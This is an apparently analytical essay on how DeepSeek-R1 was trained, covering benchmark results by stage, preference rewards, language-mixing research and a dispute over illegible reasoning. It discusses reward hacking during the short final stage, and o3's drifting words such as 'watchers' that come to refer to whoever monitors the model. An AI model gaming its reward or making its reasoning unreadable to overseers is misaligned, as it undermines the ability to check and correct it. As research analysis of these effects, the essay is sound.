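| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
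| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, print in bold the scores that passed a significance test at the 1% level, but they don't say which models the test compared. The bold score is R1's in the first six rows above and R1-Zero's in the last two. I would be wary of the AIME result in particular, because R1 leads R1-Zero there by only 1.9 points, or about half a problem out of 30.

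### What a few thousand examples did

R1 scored 37 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about form. Of those points, 25 came with the first stage, before DeepSeek had used any preference reward. V3-Base scored 58.6, 12 points above R1-Zero. If DeepSeek prompted the two models the same way, roughly half of the 25-point gain came from discarding R1-Zero's weights and starting again from V3-Base, and the other half came from the training examples.

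Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, but 43 points above V3-Base's 15.6%. R1-Zero had gained 62 points over the base model through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Dev1, a fresh copy of the base model trained on a few thousand written solutions, achieved about 70% of that gain. It still depended on the earlier reinforcement learning, since R1-Zero wrote the solutions.

The AlpacaEval score doubled with Dev1, perhaps partly because the cold-start examples taught the model to write a proper solution in its closing summary, the only part the AI judge read. This helps users who skip the chain of thought, but it doesn't mean Dev1 became twice as good at answering open-ended requests.

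The examples did not fix every formatting problem. Dev1 scored even lower than R1-Zero on Aider, the code-editing test. But accuracy on LiveCodeBench's medium-difficulty programming problems rose from 58.8% to 73.3%, perhaps because DeepSeek had collected more than 7,600 contest problems for this stage.

Factual recall fell after both SFT stages and rose after both later rounds of reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, the five models scored 30.3, 17.8, 28.2, 24.9 and 30.1. C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, followed the same pattern. Maths and code problems contain few obscure facts, so the reinforcement learning probably made the model better at retrieving facts it had learned in pretraining.

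### What the later stages added

Dev2 is the easiest model to interpret because it is Dev1 with more training. Its AIME score rose by 15 points and its score on the Chinese olympiad by 16. Its IF-Eval score barely changed, while AlpacaEval rose by 6 points and ArenaHard fell by 4. Rewarding correct answers raised math scores, as it had for R1-Zero, but had little effect on usability.

That is slightly surprising, because R1-Zero scored below its base model on IF-Eval after similar training. Dev1 may have learned habits from the cold-start examples that it kept through reinforcement learning. The run may also have been too short to cause the same decline, but DeepSeek does not report its length.

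Dev3 improved most on Aider, by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the added software engineering data. IF-Eval and AlpacaEval each rose by about 6 points. Some of those gains may come from the short chains of thought that DeepSeek had V3 write before some answers to general requests. These started with who the user is and what they need, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek found that this helped the model notice format constraints.

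Without any preference reward of its own, Dev3 scored 62.1 on AlpacaEval and 78.1 on IF-Eval. V3, whose SFT data Dev3 shared, scored 70.0 and 86.1 after a more conventional round of reinforcement learning. The final stage took R1 well past V3 on AlpacaEval but left it almost 3 points behind on IF-Eval.

### What R1 lost

R1 never returned to R1-Zero's level on two of the hardest tests. It scored 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.8 for R1-Zero, and 78.8 on the Chinese olympiad, compared with 88.1. These lower scores are not necessarily another alignment tax.

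Both scores dropped at Dev1, before any preference reward, and rose at every later stage, including the last, so the timing doesn't support blaming preference rewards for the drop. Between Dev3 and R1, scores fell on only three of the 20 benchmarks DeepSeek reports, by 0.2 points on two of them and by 3.2 on the third, a set of Chinese factual questions. Preference rewards could still have caused a small loss in the final stage, because 1,300 steps of training on checkable problems came first and could have offset it. Ouyang and colleagues offset most of InstructGPT's loss in a similar way, by mixing in pretraining text.

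Another possible explanation is that R1 had less reinforcement learning. All of its training took 41,000 GPU-hours, while R1-Zero's took 101,000. R1's first round of reinforcement learning also lacked the doubled answer length that had helped R1-Zero. The cold-start stage may also have hurt performance by rewriting R1-Zero's raw reasoning in a style people like. DeepSeek concedes that the raw reasoning might have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". The published scores can't separate these causes.

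### Who supplied the judgments

People shaped R1 mostly by rewriting reasoning, checking rewrites and verifying the traces that V3 produced for general requests. DeepSeek does not describe anyone ranking answers at any stage.

V3 ranked the pairs of answers for the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek showed it each pair four times, shuffling the order of the answers. Each time, V3 had to write its own answer first, then look for mistakes in both candidates and give one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept the pair only if the average difference was greater than 1.

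If the verdicts are scored as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a pair with verdicts of 2, 1, 1 and 1 averages 1.25 and stays. A pair where V3 picks whichever answer comes first would get something like 1, −1, 1 and −1, which averages 0, so DeepSeek drops it. The threshold also removes every pair where V3 had a consistent but slight preference, so the reward model learns little about close calls from the 66,000 remaining pairs. DeepSeek also matched the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

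*DeepSeek-R1* gives no indication of whether people or a model marked the safety reward model's training examples as safe or unsafe.

Human preferences may have entered earlier, through V3's training, but little is publicly known about this. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers on disclosure, finds in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that DeepSeek has not made clear how it acquired all the data for turning V3 into R1. Disclosure improved slightly during peer review, when reviewers' comments led the team to add details about the kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A later commentary, presented in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, still calls the disclosure opaque and the work hard to reproduce.

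The tests of open-ended answers also relied on an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which compared the models on two benchmarks, ArenaHard and AlpacaEval. DeepSeek had taken the prompt for its V3 judgments from ArenaHard, so R1 was trained on V3's judgments and then tested on ArenaHard by a judge with much the same instructions about what makes an answer good. The helpfulness reward model and GPT-4 Turbo also both assessed only the final summary. This overlap could explain some of R1's 16.7-point gain on ArenaHard in the last stage. It is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because scores on AlpacaEval, which has its own judging protocol, rose even more.

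The helpfulness reward did not score the chain of thought, so it did not directly train R1 to make its reasoning readable or pleasing. Readability came from the rewritten examples, the filters and the language reward. The safety reward model scored the whole response, so judgments of acceptability could still influence R1's chain of thought.

### Reward hacking and the short final stage

DeepSeek used preference rewards for only 400 steps because, with longer training, performance on Codeforces fell while the helpfulness reward kept rising. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model finds unintended ways to score well.

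GRPO makes a flawed reward model especially easy to exploit. Suppose R1 writes four equally good birthday messages, and two of them end with a cheerful offer of further help. The reward model scores the plain ones 1.00 and the cheerful ones 1.02. GRPO subtracts the mean, 1.01, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.01. If the other rewards are equal, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as those that separated right from wrong maths answers in the earlier example. A checker would have given all four messages the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from them. A reward model almost never produces an exact tie, so a tiny bias can push the model in the same direction across many requests.

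The drift penalty could hardly have stopped this, because DeepSeek kept most of the settings from the first round, in which the penalty was as weak as it had been for R1-Zero. DeepSeek could have retrained the reward model whenever the model in training found a new weakness, but it considered that too expensive and complicated, and stopped training early instead. DeepSeek says its general policy for tasks without a reliable reward is to use human annotation to create example answers, then run reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

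The evidence for reward hacking is one graph of reward against Codeforces performance. It shows that training on the helpfulness reward could harm programming, but it doesn't prove that the reward model was wrong about helpfulness. The reward model's training data contained no reasoning questions. A language model could become more helpful on everyday requests and still lose programming skill because it was practising something else, much as early versions of InstructGPT lost reading comprehension. To tell hacking from forgetting, DeepSeek would have needed people to judge whether the later, higher-scoring answers were better. Either problem would justify keeping the stage short, but the remedy for forgetting is to add more programming problems to the training mix, while the remedy for hacking is a better reward.

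### How much the preferences explain

The last of the four training stages improved AlpacaEval results the most. On the log-odds scale from earlier sections, the stages contributed 1.12, 0.23, 0.26 and 1.46, so the last made up a little under half of the total gain. In percentage points, the first and last stages gained almost the same amount, 25.4 and 25.5, but these scores are win rates against a fixed opponent, and going from 62% to 88% takes a larger improvement than going from 25% to 50%. ArenaHard gives a similar result, with log-odds gains of 1.06 for the first stage and 1.35 for the last.

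Preferences are the most likely cause of that last gain, because the other parts of the training had done little for these scores before. Checker-based reinforcement learning between Dev1 and Dev2 had raised AlpacaEval by only 6 points and lowered ArenaHard, so another 1,300 steps of it are unlikely to have added 25 points. The preference stage was also short, at 400 steps. If DeepSeek kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions, the stage covered at most 12,800 requests, less than half of the 31,000 that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT.

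The final 400 steps added a preference reward, but they were also the first time the model was trained on general requests with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* credits R1's IF-Eval score to instruction-following data in the last SFT and reinforcement learning stages. DeepSeek published no run of the final stage without the preference reward, so the 5 points R1 gained on that test could have come from this data, the preference reward, or extra training of any kind.

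R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the final stage, the largest gain of any stage. DeepSeek had seen the helpfulness reward lower that rating, so the gain almost certainly came from the checkers. Anyone who compared only the models before and after this stage would have credited the gain to preference training.

Human votes provide some check on these AI verdicts. A week after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Google Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models on a request of their own. The ranking adjusts for length and formatting, so tidy layout alone doesn't explain R1's position. An assistant whose helpfulness labels came from another model could therefore satisfy people about as well as the best rivals of January 2025. DeepSeek reports no such votes for R1-Zero or the three checkpoints, so we don't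 know how many of those visitors would already have been satisfied with Dev3.

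## Language mixing: how common it is, whether it helps and what preventing it costs

DeepSeek added a reward to stop R1 from mixing languages as R1-Zero had. A short program can compute this reward, so it is a good test of how far a rule can replace a human rater. Outside researchers have since counted how often models mix languages, and they disagree about whether mixing helps.

### DeepSeek's language reward

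The reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$r_{\text{lang}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}.$$

DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the reward, for reasoning problems and general requests alike.

As in the earlier GRPO example, a model might give four answers to a maths problem, two correct and two wrong. In each pair, one answer is entirely in English and the other is 60% English and 40% Chinese. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all four, the correct English answer gets 2.0, the correct mixed answer 1.6, the wrong English answer 1.0 and the wrong mixed answer 0.6. The mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation 0.54, so the advantages are about +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. With the accuracy reward alone they were +1, +1, −1 and −1. The correct English answer now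 has a larger advantage than the correct mixed one, but the mixed one still becomes more likely.

Mixing languages still increases the total reward if it raises accuracy by more than it lowers the language reward. Writing 40% of the words in Chinese does so only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. For 2% of the words, a gain of just over 2 points is enough. The language reward therefore strongly discourages whole paragraphs in another language but has little effect on single words.

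GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so even a small language penalty can have a large effect when every answer is correct. Suppose all four answers are correct, three are entirely in English, and the fourth is 10% Chinese. The rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, and the advantages are +0.58 for each English answer and −1.73 for the mixed one. The language reward therefore lets the model learn language consistency from easy problems like this one, from which it would otherwise learn nothing.

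To measure the reward's effect, DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, with and without it. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable on the maths benchmark and slightly lower on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score because people find the output more readable.

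*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a loss of accuracy in DeepSeek-R1. This overstates the finding, since the comparison used the 7-billion-parameter model and found a loss only in coding. That loss may be a side effect of how the reward counts words. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* makes no exception for code, so if English keywords and variable names count as words, a Chinese chain of thought loses reward when it names parts of a program.

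### How often models mix languages

Li and colleagues gave ten models the 500 problems of MATH500 in both English and Chinese. They removed formulas from the responses and counted every change between English and Chinese text. The table shows eight of the models. QwQ is a series of reasoning models that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5.

| Model | Chinese problems with a switch | Average switches per Chinese problem | Tokens in the other language (Chinese problems) | English problems with a switch |
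|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |

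These models almost never used Chinese when answering maths questions asked in English, but they used English fairly often when the questions were in Chinese. R1 did so more often than R1-Zero, although DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid mixing languages. Li and colleagues suggest their sampling method may explain this. They always took the most probable token, so a switch with a 10% chance at some point never happened. DeepSeek tests its models at a temperature of 0.6, where such switches do occur.

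The two ways of counting also rank the models differently. R1 switched far more often, but R1-Zero wrote about twice as much of its text in the other language. Among the responses that contained a switch, R1-Zero averaged about 2 switches and R1 about 16. R1-Zero therefore seems to have switched rarely but for longer stretches, while R1 inserted single words and short phrases. A reward for the share of words in the target language should produce R1's pattern, because short switches barely lower that share. By that measure R1 did improve on R1-Zero, but the evidence is thin, since about four responses written mostly in English could account for R1-Zero's whole 0.82%.

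Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers language mixing, but they call this preliminary because most of the models they tested went through several kinds of training. The jump from 8.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview supports their conclusion. The result for R1-Zero does not support it, because R1-Zero is the only model in the table that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, and it mixed languages on about as many problems as V3, a conventional assistant. (V3-Base is a poor baseline because it often rambled about unrelated things.) Models can also learn mixing from fine-tuning data. Two smaller models that DeepSeek had only fine-tuned on R1-style data switched languages on 21% and 24% of the Chinese problems.

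Mixing is more common when questions are in languages other than English. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested R1 and other reasoning models, though not R1-Zero, on questions in up to 15 languages. They identified the language of each line of the models' reasoning and computed the entropy of the mix, which is 0 when every line is in the same language and rises as the mix becomes more even. On logic puzzles, R1's average entropy was 0.02 for English, 0.08 for Chinese and 0.48 for French. Mixing generally increased with difficulty and was greater in science and maths than in other subjects. Final answers mostly stayed in the user's language.

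Entropy doesn't show which language a model reasons in, so a model that reasons entirely in English about an Arabic question scores 0, the same as one that reasons entirely in Arabic. R1's low score of 0.01 for Japanese therefore doesn't show that it reasoned in Japanese. DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason and even answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

### What other developers saw

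*Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the French company Mistral trained with checkers, starting from its assistant Mistral Medium 3. In early runs without a language constraint, this model also often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was still coherent, so language mixing and incoherent reasoning are separate problems.

Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. During training, a program removed formulas and code, and a small classifier then identified the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer. The model received an extra reward of 0.1 if all three matched, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. The prompt also told the model to reason in the user's language. Mistral reports that with these measures the model rarely switched languages and could reason in languages outside the translated set. The classifier assigns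 one language to a whole text, so it probably misses an occasional foreign word.

Magistral Medium scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the six other languages. Mistral says the language constraint may have contributed to the lower scores. But the starting model's score dropped about as much on the translated problems, so the constraint probably explains little of the gap.

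Magistral also kept its ability to follow instructions through training with checkers, unlike R1-Zero. Its score on Mistral's version of IF-Eval rose from 86.8 to 87.4. Like DeepSeek's Dev1, Magistral could already follow instructions before this training began.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles, with rewards for format and correct answers. Chinese words gradually appeared in its English responses, and responses that contained them generally scored lower. The team concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning and that developers should penalise it, though the team did not do so in this experiment.

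That conclusion is too strong. Wang and colleagues found more mixing on harder puzzles of the same type, and models get harder puzzles wrong more often whatever language they use. The trend during training is also hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' conclusion. If Chinese words had lowered the reward, reinforcement learning should have made them rarer, but they became more common.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to repeating R1-Zero. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes with a reward only for correct answers, and used no format reward, language reward or penalty for drifting from the starting model. The models still quickly learned to use the required markers, because the checker looked for the answer between them and gave 0 if it found none. A checker does not indirectly reward keeping to one language in this way.

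Hu and colleagues tracked response length and words such as "wait" and "recheck", but neither measure shows whether the responses switched languages. They released their models, though, so anyone could run Li and colleagues' count on them. Olmo 3 RL-Zero would be even better to test, because the Allen Institute has documented its pretraining data. Unlike QwQ, both sets of models went straight from pretraining to RLVR.

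### Whether mixing helps reasoning

Some language switches look useful. While solving a problem in Chinese, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the English word "undefined" for the result of dividing by zero. Li and colleagues point out that the English word is one token, while the two Chinese alternatives are two tokens each and more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". Sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, but it often failed to solve those problems.

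Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when it answered Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91% to 85%, which is more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, the model did better when it was restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues think this is because it reasons about these questions better in Chinese but switches to English by default.

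The 5.6 points may overstate the value of mixing. Blocking a word forces the model to continue from a sentence it would not have written, which it was not trained to do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the blocking itself may harm performance. DeepSeek's experiment avoids this problem because its model could learn to work in one language during training, and its maths performance stayed about the same. The two results are compatible if a model that relies on English words performs worse when they are suddenly blocked, but can learn to work without them with little loss in performance.

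Li and colleagues also compared the model's answers with and without individual language switches, and labelled a switch helpful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. In the test portion of the MATH500 data, 1,699 of 2,144 switches made no difference, 241 helped and 204 did harm. If helping and harming were equally likely, the 445 switches that changed the outcome would split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. Any small change early in a long chain of thought can alter its ending, so many of the helpful and harmful labels may be due to chance.

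They then trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help and used it to allow, block or force switches as the model wrote. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions. Each exam test set held about 24 questions, so the second gain is less than one question per set. These results suggest that well-chosen switches may help a little, but they are weak evidence that a model chooses its own switches well.

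Wang and colleagues restricted the writing system instead of the language, blocking every token outside a chosen script while three models distilled from R1 reasoned. Reasoning in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also rose when the models reasoned in Latin or Chinese characters, and for all three languages the native script gave the lowest accuracy. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, requiring the native script made little difference, but requiring Chinese characters for English and French, or the Latin alphabet for Chinese, lowered accuracy.

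This is good evidence that the choice of language matters, but not that mixing does. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters worked no better than allowing only one of them. A model given a Hindi question seems to benefit from switching to a language it reasons well in, and reasoning entirely in English would be enough. Keeping Chinese puzzles in Chinese hardly reduced performance, which fits poorly with the 5.6-point drop Li and colleagues found. But the studies used different models and tasks, and technical English terms are probably more useful in maths than in puzzles about who is lying. The French result is less informative because a model restricted to the Latin alphabet can still write in English.

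### Where the mixing comes from

DeepSeek attributes language mixing to pretraining data that was mostly Chinese and English, which explains which languages R1-Zero mixed. Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this inside a distilled Llama model. On Hindi puzzles, the words its middle layers favoured were mostly in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. But the languages in the pretraining data alone can't explain why mixing increases during reinforcement learning, which adds no new text to the training.

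Language mixing may increase during training because it helps the model score higher. Li and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it was trained with GRPO on maths problems. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% in 1,800 steps. At the first four checkpoints, mixed responses scored higher than single-language responses to the same problems, so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200, the single-language responses scored higher. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, the comparison at step 1,200 included only nine single-language responses.

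Even if mixed-language answers were consistently correct more often, that would not show that mixing caused the success. GRPO raises the probability of everything in a successful answer, including features that did not contribute to it. If longer or more exploratory answers are more often correct and also contain more foreign words, training will make foreign words more common too. By step 1,800 every response was mixed, so there were no single-language answers left to reward, even if they would have been better.

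These explanations probably each account for part of the mixing. Pretraining teaches the model several languages, some better than others. Switching into a stronger language sometimes helps, especially when the question is in a language the model handles poorly. Much of the remaining switching looks like drift that a reward for correct answers doesn't correct. Most switches made no difference to the answer, and DeepSeek's small model kept its maths performance when training discouraged switching. There is little evidence that mixing helps with questions in English.

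### What a language rule can restore

Developers can largely stop long switches between languages without preference labels. DeepSeek's rule counts words and Mistral's uses a small classifier, and neither seems to reduce accuracy much when used during training. But the training problems have to include more than one or two languages. DeepSeek used Chinese and English, and R1 still mixed languages on French questions. Mistral covered seven languages and reports that this consistency carried over to other languages.

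People still have to decide which language the model should use. A Hindi speaker can check reasoning in Hindi more easily, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning in English would be more accurate. A rule can enforce either choice, but it can't distinguish a useful switch to a word like "undefined" from a pointless switch, because both count as one word in the wrong language.

The language reward also doesn't make the reasoning understandable. An English chain of thought would still score 1.0 if all its words were shuffled. To make R1 readable, DeepSeek also relied on rewritten examples, and a person or a model has to read the text to rewrite it.

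## The dispute over unreadable reasoning in R1, R1-Zero and o3

Judging whether reasoning is readable requires a reader, unlike counting language switches. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Arun Jose had a language model grade how readable the reasoning of 14 other models was. His scores for DeepSeek's models were among the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards makes reasoning unreadable. But a re-run in April 2026 suggested that R1's worst scores came from a badly configured server. That left OpenAI's o3 as the main example, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained o3.

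### Jose's study

Ten of the 14 models were reasoning models: R1-Zero, R1, QwQ, a larger Qwen model and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The others were DeepSeek-V3, the assistant Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. Jose gave the 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and removed the answer options to make the questions harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the chains of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text. A score of 1 meant the text read like ordinary prose, 3 meant it had some clipped phrases, and above 5 meant it was hard to follow.

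R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78 and the distilled models about 3.3. In one chain of thought about counting the possible products of a reaction, R1 began in plain English but near the end was writing fragments such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote text like this, then returned to clear prose for its answer. The later parts of a chain of thought were usually the least legible, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning even after Jose adjusted for length.

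V3 almost never wrote illegible text, and Jose took this as a sign that reinforcement learning was the cause. But R1-Zero and R1 started from V3-Base, not V3, and V3 had also been through reinforcement learning, which weakens the comparison. V3 also doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, so it is less likely to reach the stage at which the other models' text got worse.

Jose ran two experiments on QwQ to test whether the illegible text was useful. In the first, he cut each chain of thought where it became illegible and forced the model to answer from what remained. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. He concluded that the model got some use from the illegible part.

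That doesn't follow, because the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later. Suppose a model adding 27, 35 and 18 writes "27 + 35 = 62", then ten nonsense words, then "62 + 18 = 80". Cutting the text at the first nonsense word also removes the second sum, so the model may get the answer wrong even if the nonsense contributed nothing to the answer.

In the second experiment, Jose drew 100 answers to each question and compared those with legible reasoning to those with illegible reasoning. Illegible reasoning was associated with correct answers on some questions and wrong answers on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (0.061). Another researcher later gave QwQ complete chains of thought and had it answer from them. QwQ was correct more often with the less legible chains, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. If the illegible text were a more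 efficient private code, it should have outperformed plain English in tests like these.

Jose favored the explanation that words with no reasoning content can persist through training because they appear in successful answers, as some language switches may, and perhaps because they help prompt the next step. He expected that developers could train models to write more clearly with little loss of performance.

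### The re-run with another host

DeepSeek has published R1's weights, but few researchers have the hardware to run such a large model, so most pay a hosting company. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to these companies, and it sent his R1 requests to Targon. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had often used R1 through OpenRouter and found its reasoning fluent, except at some hosts, where it lapsed into strings of unrelated words. He suspected that Jose had used one of those hosts.

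To check, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three answers per question and the same judge, but sent the requests to a company called Novita.

| R1's answers | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scored 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

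No answer in the re-run scored above 5. With about 300 answers per run, the rise in fully correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall in incorrect answers is probably too large for that. The difference was greatest on the questions where Targon's reasoning was worst. Where it averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's answers to the same questions.

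The accuracy figures suggest that the other company's setup was faulty, not that Novita had cleaned up R1's natural style. A faulty setup can easily make a model worse at chemistry, but a hosting company is very unlikely to make it better by accident. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek no longer offered R1, so there was no official version to compare against.

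A server fault could also explain why the reasoning got worse as it went on. A model generates each word based on its earlier output, so one wrong word makes another more likely. A fault would less clearly explain why the final answers in Jose's data stayed readable.

Jose called the re-run convincing and conceded that his paper did not support some of its claims. He said he should have checked each host's copy of the model on a capability test before relying on its output. He still defends the QwQ experiments because he thinks QwQ's results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of this. He also argues that a model can do better with illegible reasoning than with none, even if clear reasoning would help it more. Nostalgebraist agrees that this is possible and says the re-run did not test it.

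Another problem was the judge, GPT-4o. Jose reports feedback that it gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. An AI judge may give bad scores to both a terse line of correct algebra and a line of random words, although an expert could check the algebra. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar limits of AI judges and reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

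Nobody appears to have re-run R1-Zero, so its score of 4.59 may be roughly right or may have the same fault as R1's original score. If Jose's original scores are right, DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 readable, including the rewritten examples, improved legibility by only 0.29 points. Comparing R1-Zero's old score with R1's new one gives an improvement of 2.31 points, but part of that gap may come from a server fault rather than a difference between the models. The remaining evidence on R1-Zero is informal. Guo and colleagues called its reasoning hard to read, but ARC Prize saw almost no incoherence in it on visual puzzles.

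### What changed in o3

The reasoning of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, is strange in a different way, because it reuses a small set of English words, such as "vantage", "illusions", "parted" and "disclaim", where they make no obvious sense. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. At that multiple, a word that normally appears once in ten million words would appear six times in every thousand. The odd words were more common on GPQA questions than in tests for scheming, so they weren't just a reaction to unusual test scenarios.

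Some words also seem to have changed meaning. A March 2026 OpenAI study by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to something outside the story in the prompt, such as whoever might be checking or scoring the model. The researchers had to read a lot of output by hand to notice this. The change is hard to spot because a sentence about an "aggregator" looks normal even if the reader misunderstands the word, whereas "illusions parted vantage" obviously makes no sense.

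This is the best evidence that training for capability can shift the meanings of words. The evidence is imperfect because all five test scenarios in the comparison involved situations, such as falsifying a log, where the model might naturally think about who was checking. If the model thought about checkers more often, "watchers" would refer to them more often even if the word's meaning hadn't changed. That explanation works less well for "aggregator", which is an unusual name for a grader in any context.

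Schoen has worked with OpenAI, and that work also appears among the papers of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. He had assumed that long runs of repeated words came from reinforcement learning for capability. When he gained access to versions of o3 from before its safety training, he found far fewer of them, and he now attributes the worst repetition to the safety training.

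That training used a method described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI lists the method in its technical documentation for o3. According to Schoen, this stage included SFT directly on chains of thought. That seems to have made o3's text worse, although it might be expected to make the text more normal, as DeepSeek's rewritten examples were meant to do for R1. Schoen's evidence shows when the repetition increased but not why, and OpenAI has released only a few of the earlier transcripts, so outsiders can't check how large the change was.

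Researchers also disagree about whether o3's odd words are useful in its reasoning. When nostalgebraist asked o3 what a phrase made of these words meant, the model counted letters, tried synonyms and tested simple ciphers. It then got stuck writing one 14-word phrase 14 times, and showed no sign of recognising the words as its own. This suggested to nostalgebraist that the repetition was not useful. Schoen agrees that exact repetition is not useful, but does not think this is true of every use of the words. He points out that a model might be able to use a word in its reasoning without being able to explain it to a user.

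### Whether unreadable reasoning is the default

Schoen argues that if a reward depends only on the result, the meanings of words will drift unless developers prevent it. People who share a language keep each other's usage consistent, but a reward for correct answers doesn't do this for a model. Schoen compares the drift to private notes, which can become unreadable to others even when the writer isn't trying to hide anything. He does not claim that models invent a whole new language, or that every model will repeat itself like o3.

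Schoen's evidence includes o3, DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero and a report from Meta on training a code model. Meta's researchers found that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning, because it lowers the reward, but can increase later if some successful answers contain it. This is the mechanism Jose proposed, and Meta's researchers observed it in a model unrelated to OpenAI's. Schoen also cites a 2024 experiment in which training for correct answers made a model's solutions harder for people to check.

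Nostalgebraist thinks o3 is the exception. He has read reasoning from many other families of models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and found all of it much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3. He concludes that rewarding correct answers doesn't push strongly towards either readable or unreadable text, and that the result depends on the model's starting point and training details. If o3's style were the default, he would expect some other developer to have arrived at it by following a simple recipe and not caring about legibility. DeepSeek more or less took that approach with R1-Zero.

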